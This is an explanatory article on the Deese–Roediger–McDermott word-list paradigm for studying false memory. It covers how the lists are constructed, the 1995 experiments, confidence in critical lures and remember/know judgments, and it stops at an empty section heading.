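# Confident and "remembered" false memories in Deese–Roediger–McDermott list studies

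## The word-list procedure and what it asks people to report

People listen to a recording of a man reading fifteen words at a steady pace: bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, night, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, pillow, peace, yawn and drowsy. They then write down as many of the words as they can remember. Many of them write "sleep", which the man never said. If someone shows them the word "sleep" a few minutes later and asks whether it was on the recording, most say yes. Many are sure, and many say they remember hearing it.

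Psychologists call this the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion. James Deese reported the first such experiment in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, turned his materials into the procedure researchers use today. It is now a standard way to study false memory, meaning memory for events that never happened or that happened differently. Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, put the number of DRM studies in the thousands.

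The word-list procedure appeals to researchers largely because they have a complete record of what people heard, whereas a witness's description of a robbery usually can't be checked against a recording. Besides asking whether a word was on the list, researchers can ask how sure people are, whether they remember the moment they heard it, and which voice spoke it. In everyday life people treat confident, detailed answers to those questions as evidence that a memory is accurate, and the lists let researchers test how good that evidence is.

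### Building a list

The experimenter chooses a word to leave out, such as "chair", and builds the list from word-association norms. To compile norms, researchers give many people a word, ask each for the first word that comes to mind, and count the answers. The classic lists use norms that Russell and Jenkins published in 1954 for 100 words. The experimenter takes the 12 or 15 most common answers and puts them roughly in order from most to least common. The list for "chair" begins with table, sit, legs and seat.

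The result is a DRM list. The missing word is its critical lure, and the words people hear or see are the studied words. Roediger and McDermott sometimes departed from the norms, substituting another related word when it seemed more likely to bring the lure to mind. *From vector spaces to DRM lists* describes software that generates lists automatically, so researchers can now also build them without the norms.

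Deese's 1959 study aimed to predict intrusions, the wrong words people produce when recalling a list, rather than to study false memory in particular. Deese wrote 36 lists of 12 words, each made of the main associates of one missing word. The list for "needle", for example, included thread, pin, eye and sewing. According to *A study in False Memories* (Revelle, 2016), a set of course slides summarising the experiment, Deese tested 50 people, and intrusion rates ranged from 0% for one list to 44% for another, even though all the lists were built the same way.

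The differences between lists depended mostly on how strongly the listed words evoked the lure. The norms record associations in the other direction, from the lure to the listed words, as when people given "needle" think of "thread". Deese had a separate group of people free-associate to the words on the lists, then calculated how often, on average, a list's words led them to produce its lure. This measure, now called *backward associative strength*, correlated .87 with the rate at which the lure intruded in recall. It therefore accounts for about three quarters of the variance in intrusion rates between lists (.87 squared is about .76). For example, "butterfly" readily evokes the words on its list, but they do not evoke "butterfly", and none of Deese's subjects wrote it down.

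Hardly anyone followed up on Deese's finding, perhaps partly because word lists seemed unlikely to produce false memories. Roediger and McDermott found only 14 citations of his paper since 1969, one of them after 1983, and learned of it from the memory researcher Endel Tulving. Since Frederic Bartlett's 1932 work on how people retell folktales, psychologists had mostly assumed that people fill in gaps when they remember stories and scenes, but repeat lists by rote and make few errors. Most experiments on false memory therefore used sentences, prose, slides or film.

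### The 1995 experiments

Roediger and McDermott ran their first experiment with 36 undergraduates during a class on human memory at Rice University. They used six lists of 12 words, nearly all chosen because they had produced the most intrusions for Deese. The lures were chair, mountain, needle, rough, sleep and sweet. Roediger read each list aloud at about one word every 1.5 seconds, and the students then had two and a half minutes for *free recall*, which means writing down the words they remembered without any prompt. The instructions were to write the last few words first, then the others in any order, and to include only words they were reasonably confident had been on the list.

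The students recalled 65% of the studied words. They also recalled the critical lure on 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. All other unstudied words together intruded on only 14% of the lists, so the students were clearly not writing down whatever occurred to them. When students wrote the lure, it fell in the first fifth of their answers only 2% of the time and in the last fifth 63% of the time. They may have started guessing when they ran out of words. The low rate of other intrusions does not fully rule this out, because a sensible guess at a missing word from the sleep list would be "sleep". Roediger and McDermott suggest another possibility, that recalling the list words helps to trigger the lure.

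After all six lists came a *recognition* test, in which people see words and judge whether each one was on a list. Researchers call a word "old" if it was and "new" if it was not. The sheet held 42 words:

- 12 studied words
- the 6 critical lures
- 12 words weakly related to the lists, such as "couch" and "floor" for the chair list
- 12 words with no particular relation to any list

The students rated each word as 4 (sure it was old), 3 (probably old), 2 (probably new) or 1 (sure it was new). A rating of 3 or 4 counts as calling the word old. The ratings also give a first measure of confidence, which was often high for the lures.

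Researchers summarise a recognition test with two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of studied words that people call old, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of unstudied words that they call old. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who called every word old would have a perfect hit rate without showing any memory. The false-alarm rate for unrelated words provides a baseline for how freely people say "old", and the rate for weakly related words shows how far a loose connection to a list raises it. Researchers can then compare the false-alarm rate for critical lures with both of these rates and with the hit rate.

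The second experiment, with 30 undergraduates, was larger and better controlled. Roediger and McDermott prepared 24 lists of 15 words, including longer versions of the original six. Each student heard 16 of them in a recorded male voice, again at about 1.5 seconds a word. After each list, a tone or a knock signalled whether to recall it or do arithmetic for two minutes. Because the signal came after the list, students could not listen differently to the lists they would have to recall.

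False recall went up. Students wrote the lure for 55% of the lists they recalled, and recalled 47% of the studied words in positions 4 to 11. Recall is worst in the middle of a list, though, and students recalled 62% of the studied words overall. The difference between 55% and 47% also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .08). The safest conclusion is that people recalled the lure about as often as the words in the middle of the list.

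One student told the experimenters afterwards that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a word that was not on them. She was the only subject who never falsely recalled a lure. Roediger and McDermott replaced her, so the 55% false recall rate comes only from subjects who did not report noticing this.

The recognition test in this experiment had 96 words. Half were studied words, three from each list the students had heard. The others were the 24 critical lures, and 24 ordinary list words from the eight lists that a given student had not heard. The unheard lists made it possible to check whether words like "chair" attract false alarms even when students have not just heard "table," "sit" and "legs."

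For each word they called old, the students then made either a remember or a know judgment, a distinction Tulving had introduced in 1985. A *remember judgment* is a report that one recollects something specific about the word's presentation, such as how the speaker said it, the word that came before it, or a thought one had on hearing it. A *know judgment* is a report that one is sure the word was presented but recollects nothing specific about it. The instructions tied the choice to the recording, so remembering that one had written "sleep" on the recall sheet was not grounds for a remember judgment. In earlier experiments people had mostly given know judgments to their false alarms, and Roediger and McDermott incorrectly expected the same here.

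### Why the lure comes to mind

*How gist and association affect false memory* (Chang, Brainerd and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two standard explanations. The *activation/monitoring framework* treats words as nodes in a network, with closer links between words that evoke each other more often. Hearing "bed" activates its node, and some of the activation spreads to "sleep". More spreads from "tired", "doze" and the rest of the list, until "sleep" is highly active although nobody has said it. At the test, people have to work out where that activation came from. If they fail, they report having heard a word that they had only thought of, perhaps without noticing. *Fuzzy-trace theory* proposes that people store two kinds of memory side by side. Verbatim traces hold the particular words and how they sounded, while gist traces hold what the words had in common. "Sleep" fits the gist of its list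 perfectly, so someone relying on gist will accept it. A good verbatim trace works against this error, but verbatim traces fade faster than gist traces.

### How well the effect holds up

The DRM effect replicates very well. Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, publicly registered their plans and then repeated nine well-known experiments online, including the DRM procedure. They tested people twice, three or four days apart, with 80 people getting the same materials the second time and 80 getting new ones. All nine effects appeared both times, and none shrank overall the second time. Zwaan and colleagues chose effects already known to be robust, so the results offer little reassurance about psychology at large. But they do settle the practical worry that people who have done the DRM task before might stop making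 the error.

The review by Coane and colleagues reports that explicit warnings given before the list reduce the illusion but don't eliminate it. The same review reports the effect in languages as different as Portuguese and Japanese, across age groups, and in people with dementia. Lists with as few as four or five related words can produce it, but *Associative Processes in False Recall and False Recognition* found that intrusions of the lure rose steadily with the number of associates people had studied. Recent false recall rates are close to the original ones. People in *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm* falsely recalled an average of 2.13 of 5 lures, or 43%, with large differences between individuals.

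Lists differ at least as much as people do. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists, the 24 from 1995 and 12 newer ones, all written to produce false memories:

| Critical lure | Falsely recalled by | Falsely recognised by |
|---|---|---|
| window, sleep | 60% or more | over 80% |
| king | 10% | 27% |

"King" is a puzzle, because the words on its list bring "king" to mind fairly readily, so backward association cannot be the only factor. The spread between lists also means that any rate of false memory depends on which lists were used. The 40% rate in the first 1995 experiment came from six lists chosen largely because they had worked well in 1959, and "sleep", the example nearly everyone uses, is one of the strongest lists.

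The results can also depend on whether a recall test comes first. Stadler and colleagues gave their recognition test after a recall test, as Roediger and McDermott had done for all the lists in their first experiment and half of those in their second. Chang and colleagues left out the recall test when they collected new norms from 530 students for 55 lists. Their students called 66% of the studied words and 60% of the critical lures old, a difference of only six percentage points. In older norms for the same lists, where recall came first, the figures were 80% and 59%. Recalling a list first thus made people better at recognising the studied words but, averaged over the lists, barely changed their false alarms to the lures.

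Chang and colleagues also had 150 students rate how strongly the words in each list were related in meaning, as a measure of gist. False recall of the lure correlated .73 with backward associative strength but only .37 with the gist ratings. False recognition without a prior recall test correlated about equally with both, at .53 for backward associative strength and .50 for gist. In a statistical model that included both measures and other properties of the lists, only gist, of the two, still predicted false recognition, and only backward associative strength still predicted false recall.

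## How sure people are of words they never heard

People call "sleep" old whether they are certain it was on the recording or think it slightly more likely than not. Confidence ratings show the difference. In the first 1995 experiment, for example, "old" covered both "probably old" and "sure old", so people could accept critical lures as often as studied words and still be less sure of them.

Researchers collect confidence in two ways. A single scale can run from "sure new" to "sure old", as it did in 1995, or people can first choose "old" or "new" and then rate how confident they are in that choice. The number of points on the scale seems not to affect how confidence relates to accuracy. *The range of confidence scales* compares ratings out of 4, 5, 20 and 100, given by 96 students in its first experiment, and finds no such effect. Average ratings from different experiments are still hard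 to compare because the labels vary. A 1 can mean "sure new" in one experiment and "a guess" in the next. A rating also depends on both how strong the evidence is and how much evidence a person wants before claiming to be sure.

### The 1995 ratings

Roediger and McDermott's 36 students rated the four kinds of word on their test sheet like this:

| Type of word | Called "old" (3 or 4) | "Sure old" (4) | "Sure new" (1) |
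|---|---|---|---|
| Studied words | 86% | 75% | 5% |
| Critical lures | 84% | 58% | 8% |
| Weakly related words | 21% | close to 0% | 44% |
| Unrelated words | 2% | close to 0% | 80% |

The students called the lures old almost as often as the words they had heard, and the difference of two percentage points was not statistically significant. They made the same mistake much less often, 21% of the time, with words loosely related to a list, such as "couch". That rate was still high compared with earlier research, which had mostly tested single related words. In a 1979 experiment with synonyms, for example, people wrongly called 20% of the synonyms and 17% of unrelated words old.

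Students called lures old almost as often as studied words (84% against 86%), but they were sure of fewer lures (58% against 75%, p < .001). Among the words they called old, they were sure of 69% of the lures (58/84) and 87% of the studied words (75/86), and rated the rest "probably old". The mean ratings, which include the rejected words, were 3.3 for lures and 3.6 for studied words, also a significant difference.

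Jou and Flores (2013) point out in their survey of the evidence, *How are false memories distinguishable from true memories in the Deese–Roediger–McDermott paradigm?*, that researchers regularly cite the 1995 paper and another from 1996 to show that people have high confidence in the lures. Both papers found slightly but significantly lower confidence in lures than in studied words.

The students were sure they had heard 58% of the lures, which nobody had said, but they were almost never sure of a weakly related word. They confidently rejected 80% of the unrelated words but only 8% of the lures. By both measures, they responded to the lures far more as they did to studied words than to other new words.

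Several features of the experiment probably pushed the ratings up. The lists were unusually strong, and the students had already written down 40% of the lures in the recall tests. Each lure also came last in a block of seven words on the test sheet, after two studied words and two weakly related words from the same list, which Roediger and McDermott acknowledge may have primed it.

### Students and older adults

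A second study collected ratings on more lists, and its results were less dramatic for students. Norman and Schacter (1997), in *False recognition in younger and older adults*, tested 24 Harvard undergraduates and 24 people with an average age of 67. They reused the lists and study procedure from the second 1995 experiment, with recall tests after half of the lists, but had people rate the 96 test words on the four-point scale from the first experiment. Some sets of percentages do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

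| Group and type of word | "Sure old" | "Probably old" | "Probably new" | "Sure new" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, studied words | 60% | 14% | 16% | 10% |
| Students, critical lures | 30% | 22% | 29% | 21% |
| Older adults, studied words | 53% | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| Older adults, critical lures | 49% | 18% | 18% | 16% |

The students were sure of lures half as often as they were sure of studied words. They called 52% of the lures and 74% of the studied words "old", so here the rates of "old" responses differed too. Of the words they called "old", they were sure of 58% of the lures and 81% of the studied words, a slightly wider gap than in 1995.

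The older adults rated lures and studied words much more alike than the students did. They called 67% of each kind old, and were sure they had heard 49% of the lures and 53% of the studied words, a small difference relative to the uncertainty in either figure. Their confidence in a lure depended on having heard its list, not simply on pressing 4 more freely. When they had not heard a list, they were sure of only 3% of its ordinary words and 4% of its lures, and they were more willing than the students to say that such words were definitely new.

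It is not clear why the Harvard students were so much less sure of the lures than the Rice students had been. Weaker lists and fewer recall tests are the obvious candidates. The procedure may also have contributed, because anyone who pressed 3 or 4 had to answer six questions about what they remembered about the word. Norman and Schacter told people this beforehand, which may have made some of them more careful, or just less willing to say "old".

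In many experiments, but not all, people call the lures "old" as often as the studied words. In the second 1995 experiment, students accepted 81% of the lures and 79% of the studied words from lists they had recalled, and 72% and 65% from lists they had not. People accepted the lures slightly less often than the studied words in the norms that Chang and colleagues collected, and much less often in the older norms for the same lists. In their reviews, Coane and colleagues describe people as highly confident in the lures, while Jou and Flores conclude that how closely false memories resemble true ones depends on how people learned the words and how researchers tested them. The two experiments with full sets of confidence ratings suggest that young adults tested within the hour are usually sure of the lures less often than of the words they heard.

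### What a delay does

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the gap between lures and studied words will shrink with time, because gist outlasts verbatim memory. Recognition rates mostly fit this prediction. Payne and colleagues (1996), in *Memory Illusions*, found that people recognised significantly fewer studied words after 24 hours, but their false recognition of the lures did not decrease.

The same divergence can begin within seconds. In *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory*, Campoy, Linde and colleagues (2026) showed people lists of only five words and tested them on each list immediately or after 3, 9 or 27 seconds of a distracting task. As the delay increased, people recognised fewer studied words and accepted more lures. Campoy and colleagues suggest that a fresh memory of how the words sounded helps people both recognise studied words and reject the lure,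 so losing it increases both kinds of error. Coane and colleagues report that the illusion can last for weeks or months, although they cite one study, by Colbert and McBride, with contrary results.

None of this shows whether people stay confident. The best evidence on that comes from Diekelmann, Landolt and colleagues (2008), in *Sleep Loss Produces False Memories*, who tested nine groups of people 9, 33 or 44 hours after they had learned the lists. For each word they called old, people rated their confidence from 1 (a guess) to 4 (sure):

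| Type of word | Called "old", range across groups | Mean confidence when called "old", range across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Critical lures | 74–88% | 3.24–3.54 |
| Studied words | 61–73% | 3.14–3.39 |
| Unrelated words | 21–35% | 2.28–2.70 |

All nine groups accepted more lures than studied words. Eight of the nine were also slightly more confident in the lures they accepted, though never by more than 0.15 of a point. In the two experiments with tests soon after the lists, people were more confident in the studied words. Among words people called old, the mean rating works out at about 3.7 for lures and 3.9 for studied words in 1995, and about 3.6 and 3.8 for Norman and Schacter's students. The scales differ, so the order of the two ratings can be compared across experiments but their levels can't. After a night or two, people seem to be at least as sure of the lures they accept as of the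 words they correctly recognise.

Diekelmann and colleagues did not test anyone immediately, so their results can't show that the delay caused the pattern. Their lists or participants might have produced the same pattern after five minutes. A decisive experiment would collect ratings for the same lists both immediately and after the delay.

Experiments on sleep loss suggest that people who make more false memory errors are not necessarily more confident in them. People who had stayed awake all night before the test accepted 88% of the lures, compared with 77% for those who had slept and 75% for those tested after an ordinary day. In another experiment, 200 mg of caffeine an hour before the test cut the rate among sleep-deprived people from 83% to 74%. Yet the groups in each experiment did not differ significantly in confidence.

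### How long the lure takes

People also take longer to recall lures than list words, though they may not notice the difference. Jou (2008), in *Recall Latencies, Confidence, and Output Positions of True and False Memories*, had students read lists on a screen, count backwards for 30 seconds and then type the words they remembered. A computer measured the time from the end of one word to the end of the next. In the first experiment, with 123 students, list words took an average of 7.6 seconds and lures took 10.9. The lures were slightly shorter words, so typing does not explain the difference. Jou and colleagues had found in 2004 that people are also slower to recognise a lure than a studied word.

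In Jou's second experiment, 82 students rated their confidence in each word as they recalled it, from 1 ("not confident at all") through 3 ("confident") to 5 ("absolutely positive"). List words averaged 4.46, lures 3.07, and other wrong words 2.62. Students were thus "confident" in the lures on average, but their ratings were closer to those for other wrong words than to those for list words.

This gap in confidence is much wider than the gaps on recognition tests. This may be partly because people write down mostly the list words they remember best, whereas a recognition test also includes words they have half forgotten. Jou's students also read the words instead of hearing them, and Jou and Flores note that reading tends to reduce false memories.

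Students gave lower ratings to words they took longer to produce, as one would expect if people judge a memory partly by how easily it comes. But they typed some lures very early, often as the second word, and took no longer to produce these than list words. They still rated lures in the first two positions lower, at an average of 4.13, compared with 4.77 for list words in the same positions. Jou concludes that people can to some extent tell true memories from false ones by more than how fast a word comes to mind.

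Jou's third experiment, with 105 students, may offer the fairest comparison because half of the lists included the critical word, so the same kind of word could be a true or a false memory. Students recalled the critical word 83% of the time when they had seen it, taking 4.2 seconds, and 35% of the time when they hadn't, taking 8.0 seconds. They recalled ordinary list words 54% of the time, taking 6.4 seconds.

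The lure "sleep" is associated with every other word on its list, whether or not it was on the recording. Most experiments compare it with studied words like "blanket" and "snore", which have weaker associations with the rest of the list. If "sleep" had been on the recording, people would probably recognise it better than either of them. A lure that is recognised as often as the average studied word may therefore still be recognised much less often than the same word would be if people had heard it.

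### Where a "sure old" comes from

Two people can give a lure a confidence rating of 4 for different reasons. One finds the word very familiar, and the other seems to recall hearing it. In *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim (2026) try to separate these cases using only confidence ratings. They reanalysed 11 published studies of memory for similar items, several of which used DRM lists.

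Their model gives each lure three possible fates. With probability *F*, a person falsely recollects it and is sure it is old. With probability *R*, the person recollects something that rules it out, such as hearing words about sleep but not "sleep" itself, and is sure it is new. Otherwise the person goes by familiarity, and says "old" if the word's familiarity exceeds a criterion, *c*. The chance of accepting a lure is then:

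P("old" for a lure) = *F* + (1 − *F* − *R*) × Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

Here *d*′ is the average difference in familiarity between lures and entirely new words, measured in standard deviations. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value, so the last term is the proportion of lures familiar enough to be called "old". In the model, only familiarity can lead to an "old" response to a new word, and the chance of that response is Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*).

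The ratings can be scored at several criteria. Counting only "sure old" responses sets a very strict criterion, and adding the less confident responses one level at a time relaxes it. As *c* becomes extremely strict, Φ falls to zero and the chance of acceptance approaches *F*. As *c* becomes extremely lenient, Φ rises to one and the chance of acceptance approaches 1 − *R*. The two ends of the curve therefore give estimates of false recollection (*F*) and rejection by recollection (*R*), and the bend between them gives an estimate of familiarity.

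The model fitted all the ratings closely. In one DRM study, lures with strong links to their lists produced more false recollection and more false familiarity than lures with weak links, but people were no better or worse at ruling them out. In another, with brain scans during the test, the estimate of false recollection was practically zero, although people accepted some lures with high confidence. In the model, those responses came from familiarity (*d*′ = 0.53).

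The estimates rest on the assumption that recollection always leads to the most extreme rating. Someone who dimly recalls a voice saying "sleep" and presses "probably old" would count as relying on familiarity. Parks and colleagues also fitted group averages, which may not describe any one person well.

Familiarity could plausibly be strong enough to make people sure they heard a word they never heard. In global matching models, a person compares a test word with the memory of every studied word and adds up the similarities. "Sleep" partly matches all fifteen words on its list, so the total can be large even though no single match is complete. *A global matching model of choice and response times* (2026) extends the approach to how long people take to make DRM recognition decisions, as well as what they decide.

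A high confidence rating does not establish that a person recollects anything in particular. Bayoud, Pierce and Gallo (2026) note in *Context reinstatement increases true and false recognition of associated words* that confidence and recollection tend to go together in recognition generally, but that people can be highly confident without recalling any specific detail.

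## Remembering and knowing

People use remember and know judgments to report the basis for an "old" response, which a confidence rating does not show. In Tulving's original 1985 procedure, they wrote "R" for remember or "K" for know beside each word they recalled or recognised.

Tulving meant "remember" and "know" judgments to mark two kinds of memory. Episodic memory holds events from a person's own life, and retrieving one brings a feeling of being back in it, which Tulving called *autonoetic consciousness*. Semantic memory holds facts, which people can use without reliving anything. Most people, for example, know that Paris is the capital of France but can't recall learning it. De Brigard argues in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness* that the concept of autonoetic consciousness lacks validity, and questions whether episodic memory requires it. Researchers who doubt Tulving's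 theory can still use the judgments as reports of what people think they recollect.

### The instructions

"Remember" and "know" have loose everyday meanings, so researchers explain them at some length. Gardiner (1988), in *Functional aspects of recollective experience*, gave students the example that people asked for their own name know it, whereas people asked which film they saw last usually remember something about seeing it.

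Suparna Rajaram published fuller instructions in 1993, which Roediger and McDermott adapted, as did Norman and Schacter. People who follow these instructions can be sure that a word was on the list and still give it a "know" judgment. "Remember" and "know" judgments should therefore differ in what comes to mind, but not necessarily in confidence.

### Why researchers expected "know"

Results like those of Gardiner's second experiment led Roediger and McDermott to expect know judgments for the lures. Students learned pairs of opposites, reading some of the second words in full and working out others from their first letters. They took a recognition test an hour or a week later. False alarms were more common after a week, and most of the increase was in know judgments. After a week, the students gave know judgments about as often to new words as to studied words.

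This makes sense if a false alarm comes from familiarity. A new word can seem familiar for many reasons, but the person didn't hear it in the list and so has no experience of hearing it to recollect. The same reasoning seemed to apply to critical lures. Activation spreading from the list should make "sleep" come to mind easily, and researchers usually attribute know judgments to this kind of ease without an obvious source. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye had also argued in 1981 that memories of real events contain more detail about time and place than memories of imagined ones. Someone who had only thought of "sleep" should therefore have little to recollect.

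### The 1995 results

The students in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment did not behave as expected, whether they had recalled a list or done arithmetic after it:

| Type of word | Called "old" | Remember | Know | Remember, as share of "old" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical lures, list recalled | 81% | 58% | 23% | 72% |
| Studied words, list recalled | 79% | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| Critical lures, list not recalled | 72% | 38% | 34% | 53% |
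| Studied words, list not recalled | 65% | 41% | 24% | 63% |
| Ordinary words from unheard lists | 11% | 2% | 9% | 18% |

After a recall test, students said they remembered 72% of the lures they accepted and 72% of the studied words they accepted. Without a recall test, the figures were 53% for lures and 63% for studied words. That gap comes mainly from the know judgments. Students said they remembered 38% of all the lures and 41% of all the studied words, but "knew" another 34% of the lures and 24% of the studied words.

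When students made ordinary mistakes, on words from lists they had not heard (bottom row), they mostly chose "know", as people had in earlier experiments. So they were not using "remember" indiscriminately. As with confidence, comparing lures with average studied words isn't quite fair, and Miller and Wolford (1999) repeated the experiment with the lure included in some lists.

### How recalling a list changes later remembering

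Students accepted a list's lure somewhat more often if they had recalled the list than if they had not (81% against 72%), but they said they remembered the lure far more often (58% against 38%). Know judgments were less common after recall (23% against 34%). Much of the effect of recall thus seems to be that students came to feel they remembered lures they would have accepted anyway.

The increase was concentrated in lures that students had written down. They later accepted 93% of these lures, giving 73% a remember judgment and 20% a know judgment. They also recognised nearly all the studied words they had written down, and said they remembered most of them. Of the lures they had not written down, they accepted 65% and said they remembered 38%. The 65% acceptance rate was higher than the 50% rate for studied words they had failed to recall, although the difference was not quite significant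 (p = .08).

The effect can't have arisen only because students wrote down the lures that already felt most like memories. Roediger and McDermott rotated the lists across students, so that each set was followed by recall as often as by arithmetic. Lures from lists followed by recall, whether or not students had written them down, received remember judgments 58% of the time, compared with 38% for lures from lists without recall. The two rates would have been the same if recall had only sorted the strong lures from the weak ones.

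Roediger and McDermott suggest that students may have remembered writing "sleep" on the recall sheet and mistaken this for hearing it, although they had been told to judge only the recording. The students may also have remembered thinking of the word while the list was playing. A third possibility comes from Larry Jacoby and colleagues, who argued in 1989 that people often take how easily something comes to mind as a sign that it happened. A student who has produced "sleep" once can easily produce it again, and can perhaps imagine clearly how it would have sounded in the man's voice. That imagined sound would satisfy the instructions for a remember judgment.

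Producing a word seems to be enough to cause part of this effect. In *The effect of forced recall on illusory recollection*, Meade and Roediger gave people lists of words from categories and required some of them to guess on a first test. Those people had more illusory memories on later tests than people warned against guessing, and the difference was larger in older adults. People may later forget that they produced a word only because they had to guess.

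### Does "remember" just mean "very sure"?

Students may have said "remember" when they were extremely sure and "know" when they were a little less sure, regardless of the instructions. If so, the 1995 remember/know judgments would add nothing to the confidence ratings. This is plausible because Tulving had already found that remember judgments went with higher confidence.

In 1996, Donaldson set out a formal version of the one-process account, in which each test word produces a single strength of evidence that is higher on average for studied words than for new ones. People have two criteria, or cut-off points, on that scale. They say "new" below the lower criterion, "know" between the two, and "remember" above the higher one. John Wixted and colleagues later defended a version in which recollection and familiarity both exist and vary in degree, but people add them together before deciding.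 A "remember" judgment then means that the total is high, which could happen with a lot of familiarity and very little recollection.

In two-process accounts, such as the model Parks and colleagues fitted to confidence ratings, recollection and familiarity contribute separately to recognition. Remember judgments reflect recollection, and know judgments reflect familiarity.

Gardiner's other experiment seemed to support the idea of two processes. Sixteen students wrote a word related in meaning to each of 36 words, while another 16 wrote a rhyme for each. An hour later, the students who had thought about meaning recognised more of the words. Their advantage was entirely in remember judgments, as both groups made know judgments at about the same rate. Gardiner argued that if "know" simply indicated a weak memory trace, thinking about meaning should have affected it at least a little.

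The one-process account can also explain this result. "Know" covers a band in the middle of the memory-strength scale, so strengthening every memory moves some words into the band from below and others out at the top. The rate of know judgments can rise or fall, depending on where the band lies, or stay the same if the two numbers match. Finding that a variable changes remember judgments but not know judgments is therefore weaker evidence for two processes than it looks.

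A better test is to estimate the distance between old and new words from each criterion separately. Both criteria lie on the same scale, so the two estimates should be the same. In the 1995 experiment, students called 72% of the lures old when they had not recalled the list. If strengths follow a normal distribution, the average lure lies 0.58 standard deviations above the lower criterion. The students also called 11% of the ordinary words from unheard lists old, so the average such word lies 1.23 below it. The distance is 0.58 + 1.23 = 1.81. The same calculation with remember judgments alone (38% and 2%) gives 1.75. For studied words, the two distances are 1.61 and 1.83.

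These values are close enough that one scale with two criteria describes the 1995 averages fairly well. The match is only weak evidence for that account, because the calculation depends heavily on a rounded 2% and group averages can hide different patterns in individuals. Even so, the high rate of remember judgments to lures does not by itself show that students recollected anything.

However, Rajaram found in 1993 that some variables affect remember and know judgments differently from ratings of "sure" and "unsure". People also sometimes say they "remember" a word they have little confidence in, or "know" one they are very confident about. These findings are hard to reconcile with the crude claim that "remember" is another word for "sure", but they are a weaker objection to Wixted's version, which allows that recollection exists.

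### Making people write down what they remember

Norman and Schacter tried to test this by asking people to write down what they remembered. Someone who gives "sleep" a remember judgment because it feels overwhelmingly familiar should find that they have nothing to write. They would then presumably change the judgment to "know" or "new".

The experiment used the 1995 lists and recall procedure with 24 Harvard undergraduates and 24 adults with an average age of 68. On the recognition test, half of each group also had to write briefly, after every word, why they gave their answer and how confident they were. The sample explanation for a "remember" judgment mentioned how the word had sounded on the tape.

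| Group | Lures: remember | Lures: know | Studied words: remember | Studied words: know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no explanation | 39% | 26% | 53% | 26% |
| Students, explanation | 32% | 45% | 54% | 25% |
| Older adults, no explanation | 58% | 22% | 51% | 22% |
| Older adults, explanation | 59% | 31% | 55% | 21% |

Requiring people to explain their answers did not significantly change how often they said they remembered a lure. The rate went from 58% to 59% among older adults and from 39% to 32% among students. People could usually write an explanation, mostly about related words on the list or thoughts they had had. Norman and Schacter conclude that strong but unspecific familiarity does not drive these false memories.

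The evidence for that conclusion is weaker for the students than for the older adults. With only 12 students in each condition, the drop of seven percentage points has a standard error of about eight, so the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction. The students who wrote explanations also gave know judgments to 45% of lures, compared with 26% for students who did not have to explain. They said they remembered 42% of the lures they accepted, compared with 60% for the other students. Some of them may have noticed that they had nothing specific to report, but writing explanations did not lead the group to reject more lures, since it accepted more overall.

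The older adults also said they remembered 10% of the lures from lists they had never heard, or 16% when they had to explain, while the students never did so in either condition. Some of the older adults were evidently more willing to say "remember" about anything, which may have inflated their figures. Subtracting those rates still leaves 48% and 43%, both higher than the students' figures.

A written explanation also can't show that the recollection came before the judgment. Someone who finds "needle" very familiar, and then has to say why, can search for a reason and remember "thread". That memory is genuine, but it may have prompted the "remember" judgment or only justified it afterwards, and the written explanation would be the same either way.

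### The wording of the instructions

Small changes in wording can affect whether people report remembering or knowing a word, which suggests that they do not have direct access to two distinct kinds of memory. In *The influence of instructions and terminology on the accuracy of remember–know judgments* (2009), McCabe and Geraci replaced "remember" and "know" with "Type A memory" and "Type B memory". Both younger and older adults then made fewer remember judgments about unstudied words. People seem to bring some of the ordinary meaning of "remember" to the test, so "I remember that word" may mean only that it was on the list.

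The word "know" also causes problems. *Reporting Recollective Experiences* criticises the standard instructions for confusing knowing as a fact that a word was on the list with finding the word familiar. A person can have either experience without the other. Norman and Schacter's instructions, for example, required certainty for a "know" judgment, while other researchers let participants choose "know" for any word that seems familiar.

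This difference bears on whether "remember" means "very sure". Suppose someone is certain that "sleep" was on the recording but recollects nothing about it. If "know" means "certain, with no recollection", the person would naturally choose it. If "know" means "it seems familiar", the person may feel that it understates their certainty and choose "remember" instead. Remember judgments would then follow confidence more closely because of how "know" was defined. *On interpreting the relationship between remember–know judgments and confidence* (2009) tested this hypothesis by giving people published instructions that described knowing as either a highly confident state or a less confident one. According to *R and F ratings are minimally affected by scale type*, such differences in emphasis change how people use the options. People also make fewer remember judgments when they first choose between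 "old" and "new" than when they choose between "remember", "know" and "new" in a single step. The 1995 experiment used two steps, so this feature probably did not inflate its results.

DRM lists pose a further problem because the usual instructions count memory for a neighbouring word as grounds for a remember judgment. After hearing fifteen words about sleep, people can recall several genuine neighbours for a word that was not on the list. Someone who claims to remember that word because it came near *bed* and *tired* is following the instructions, and is right that they heard *bed* and *tired*. In the review *Illusory recollection*, Dehon (2012) cites a 2006 study by Geraci and McCabe as evidence that the choice of instructions can affect remember judgments about lures in particular. Dehon also notes that subjects sometimes misunderstand the distinction between remembering and knowing,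 and recommends practice trials to check that they understand it.

In *Working memory differences in illusory recollection of critical lures*, Bixter and Daniel (2013) found that people's working memory capacity, their ability to hold and use information over a few seconds, predicted how often they said they remembered lures, but only when the experimenters had warned them about the illusion. This suggests that avoiding a false remember judgment takes some deliberate effort, which people make only if they know about the illusion.

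### Phantom recollection

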